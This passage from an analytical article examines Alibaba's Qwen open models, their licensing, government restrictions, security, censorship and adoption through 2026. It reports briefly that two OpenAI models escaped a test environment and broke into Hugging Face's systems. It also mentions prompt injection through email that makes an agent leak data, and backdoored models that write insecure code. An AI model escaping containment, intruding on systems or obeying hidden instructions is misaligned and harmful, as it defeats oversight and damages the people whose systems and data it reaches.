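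Many of the releases behind this finding are compressed copies, which makes it less dramatic than it sounds. Nvidia's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), for example, stores the weights of Alibaba's largest open model in a 4-bit format made for Nvidia chips, reducing them from 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits to about 1.2 terabytes, plus overhead. Nvidia notes on the page that it neither owns nor developed the original. The copy helps Nvidia sell processors and brings Alibaba more users for a model that few people could otherwise run. It is accurate to count the copy as an American model that depends on China, but that doesn't mean Nvidia's own research depends on China.

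The dependence would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models. American companies could keep using the models they already have, but they would have no new large ones to compress or fine-tune unless American developers supplied them. Some American developers have begun to do so. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1, a coding model with 118 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and takes text, images and audio. Nvidia promoted both in August.

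### What Alibaba keeps closed

Alibaba itself could end the lead by keeping its best models private. It has sold most models in its top tier, Max, only as hosted services.

| Date | Model | Can outsiders download it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The first Max model | No |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | No |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | No |
| Mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | No |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, in a reduced version |
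| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | No |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes |

The newsletter AI Central treated the spring releases as part of a move away from open weights. Alibaba had released three closed models in three days, including an image generator. The company said it would continue to publish models in "developer-friendly sizes", which suggests a lasting division between free small models and paid large ones.

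Qwen3.8-Max briefly broke that pattern. Alibaba began selling access on 2 August and published the weights within a week, a first for a Max model. But companies that want the full model still have to pay Alibaba, because the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, lacks several features of the hosted one. It can't read images or answer without reasoning first, and its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is about 262,000 tokens instead of a million.

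The timing suggests that competition pushed Alibaba to open a flagship model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a larger open model, on 16 July, and Chinese rivals had been trading the top position among open models while Alibaba kept its flagships closed. Alibaba kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed too, but it could open a later one if it falls behind again.

Closing the largest models has little direct effect on downloads, because few people download them. The indirect effect could be larger, because outsiders can't freely use a closed model to train smaller ones, as AI Singapore did with a large open Qwen model. Alibaba could still use its closed models this way, so its own small models would continue to improve.

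Delays to the small models would be a much greater threat. Interest in a new open model usually lasts about six weeks, so a developer who has to wait several months for a small Qwen4 may build a product on another model instead. So far the wait has been short. Qwen4-35B-A3B came out within five weeks of Qwen4-Max.

### The Qwen team and its most popular release

Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team's technical work and was its best-known voice among outside developers, left in March 2026. His departure raised doubts about whether Alibaba would remain as committed to open models, but Alibaba has since released Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and the first open Qwen4 model. Some of that work may have begun before he left, so Qwen4's smaller models are a better test of the new leadership than the spring releases were.

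The Qwen team hasn't slowed down. Nusca (2026) pointed out in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* that Qwen3.8 came only two months after Qwen3.7, whereas Moonshot took a year to get from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. This pace is expensive, and Alibaba's model laboratories and consumer app already lose billions of yuan a quarter. The new licence on the largest model may be an early attempt to recover some of the cost while keeping small models free.

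Qwen3.8-27B is the best evidence that Alibaba can still make a small model that people want. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, six points below the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, which has 89 times as many parameters. DeepLearning.AI called it easily the most capable model for a consumer computer at the time. It also came with all its features, unlike the open version of Qwen3.8-Max.

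The model had nearly 19,000 likes on the Hub in less than three months, according to 凤凰网科技. Likes show that people noticed it but don't measure how much they use it. Only one repository was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's summer report. Perplexity's decision to build a product on Qwen3.8-27B within weeks is stronger evidence of demand.

### What governments could restrict

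The Pentagon has put Alibaba on its list of companies that work with China's military, though Alibaba denies doing such work. US law bars the Defense Department from signing contracts with listed companies and, from a later date, from buying their products through others. The law doesn't stop private companies from downloading Qwen. The listing could still put off American firms that sell to the Pentagon, since banning Qwen from every computer is simpler than working out which projects the rules cover. The listing should matter much less to businesses in places like Jakarta or Nairobi.

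A general US ban on Chinese open models would have gone much further. Zhang reported that nearly 200 startups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government to oppose limits on American companies' use of these models. In a separate joint statement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other companies asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid restrictions. An economist quoted in the Global Times saw both as signs of confidence in Chinese AI. That reading fits the letter better than the statement, in which the companies argued for openness as a way to keep the United States in the lead. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

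Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that calls to ban open models will continue but that governments can't make such bans work. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of people. If the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country could train and publish one, and Americans would get it with less oversight.

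This argument is convincing about use but less so about downloads, because Alibaba's download lead depends on US permission. Hugging Face, a US company, supplied more than nine-tenths of Alibaba's 3 billion downloads. If a US law forced it to remove Qwen, the published count could suddenly collapse while people kept using their existing copies and got new ones from ModelScope.

Limits on chip exports affect Alibaba's cloud sooner than its downloads. People who download Qwen supply their own hardware, so a shortage of processors in Alibaba's data centres doesn't stop them, though it could slow the training of later models. Chinese developers kept releasing models rapidly through August despite earlier controls, but that was before the US announced the stricter licensing rule in November.

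US controls can make Qwen more attractive. In the summer of 2026, the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A company in Jakarta that had built its customer service on that model would have had to find a replacement at once. If the company ran Qwen on its own server, nobody else could switch it off, although Alibaba could stop publishing new versions.

In Southeast Asia and Africa, rules about data matter more than the nationality of a model's developer. Indonesia requires most public bodies to store and process their data in the country, and Kenya allows companies to send personal data abroad only under certain conditions. Such rules favour running Qwen on local servers, which helps its downloads, but they make Model Studio harder to sell where Alibaba has no suitable data centre, which holds back the cloud sales that Bloomberg credited for Qwen's reach.

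Government buyers could still reject Chinese technology for political reasons, but at least two governments have been willing to work with Alibaba. Singapore's public AI programme chose Qwen as one of several base models, and Senegal hired Alibaba to build what will become a national cloud. Because Singapore uses several models, it would face less disruption if it later had to drop one supplier.

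### Security and censorship

Companies considering Qwen commonly worry that a Chinese company will see their data. Running the model on their own computers largely removes this risk, because the weights don't send anything to Alibaba. A Kenyan hospital could disconnect the server running Qwen from the internet and still use the model to summarize patient notes.

Self-hosting gives less protection when the model works as an agent. Perplexity's Portable Computer connects to Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, so a mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in an email could make it send private information off the machine. American models carry the same risk. The user has to limit which accounts the agent can open and which messages it can send without approval.

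Keeping data at home also doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and a user couldn't find the fault by reading billions of weights. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that open models are easier to check because anyone can examine and test them. That is a good reason to test Qwen before using it, but it doesn't show that anyone has already inspected the model thoroughly.

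Critics of open models also say they lack the safeguards of closed ones. Brookings agrees but notes that safeguards can hinder defenders too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards blocked the work, The AI Wire reported. The staff finished the analysis with a quantized copy of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Qwen was not involved, but the case shows why a security team might want a capable open model at hand.

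Censorship is a more specific objection to Qwen. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, Qwen models often refuse to answer or repeat the Chinese government's position. A delivery company's customer-service bot will rarely face such a question, but a school or newspaper can't ignore the problem. Self-hosting doesn't solve it because the behaviour comes from training. Developers who have the weights can reduce it through fine-tuning, but this would take time, skill and careful testing in each language.

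These concerns are common among users of open models in general. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, ranging from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. But people who had given up on open models were about as likely to mention compliance as those who still used them. The two groups differed more on practical problems with running the models. Security worries may keep some organizations from ever trying Qwen, and a survey of current and former users would miss those organizations.

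### Adoption in autumn 2026

The autumn figures show no clear decline for Qwen. It accounted for about half of language-model downloads on the Hub in September, and its derivatives passed 170,000 by the end of November. Researchers also still prefer open models. In the latest papers from three leading AI conferences, three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure covers every open model family, but the earlier finding that Qwen is by far the most common in research suggests that it benefits most.

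Western developers did attract more attention. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model on the Hub, and reached 17th place in the popularity ranking. It averaged about 530 likes a day, compared with about 430 for Qwen3.8-27B over its first month. The comparison favors Inkling because its average covers a shorter period and likes arrive fastest just after a release. Qwen3.8-27B still holds the overall record.

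Interconnects expects the United States to regain ground slowly in adoption from early 2027, because the trend in new activity has already begun to reverse. Total downloads would be slow to show this, because software would keep downloading old Qwen models for years even if developers stopped choosing Qwen for new projects. The number of new derivatives would fall sooner, but the autumn total shows no sign of a decline.
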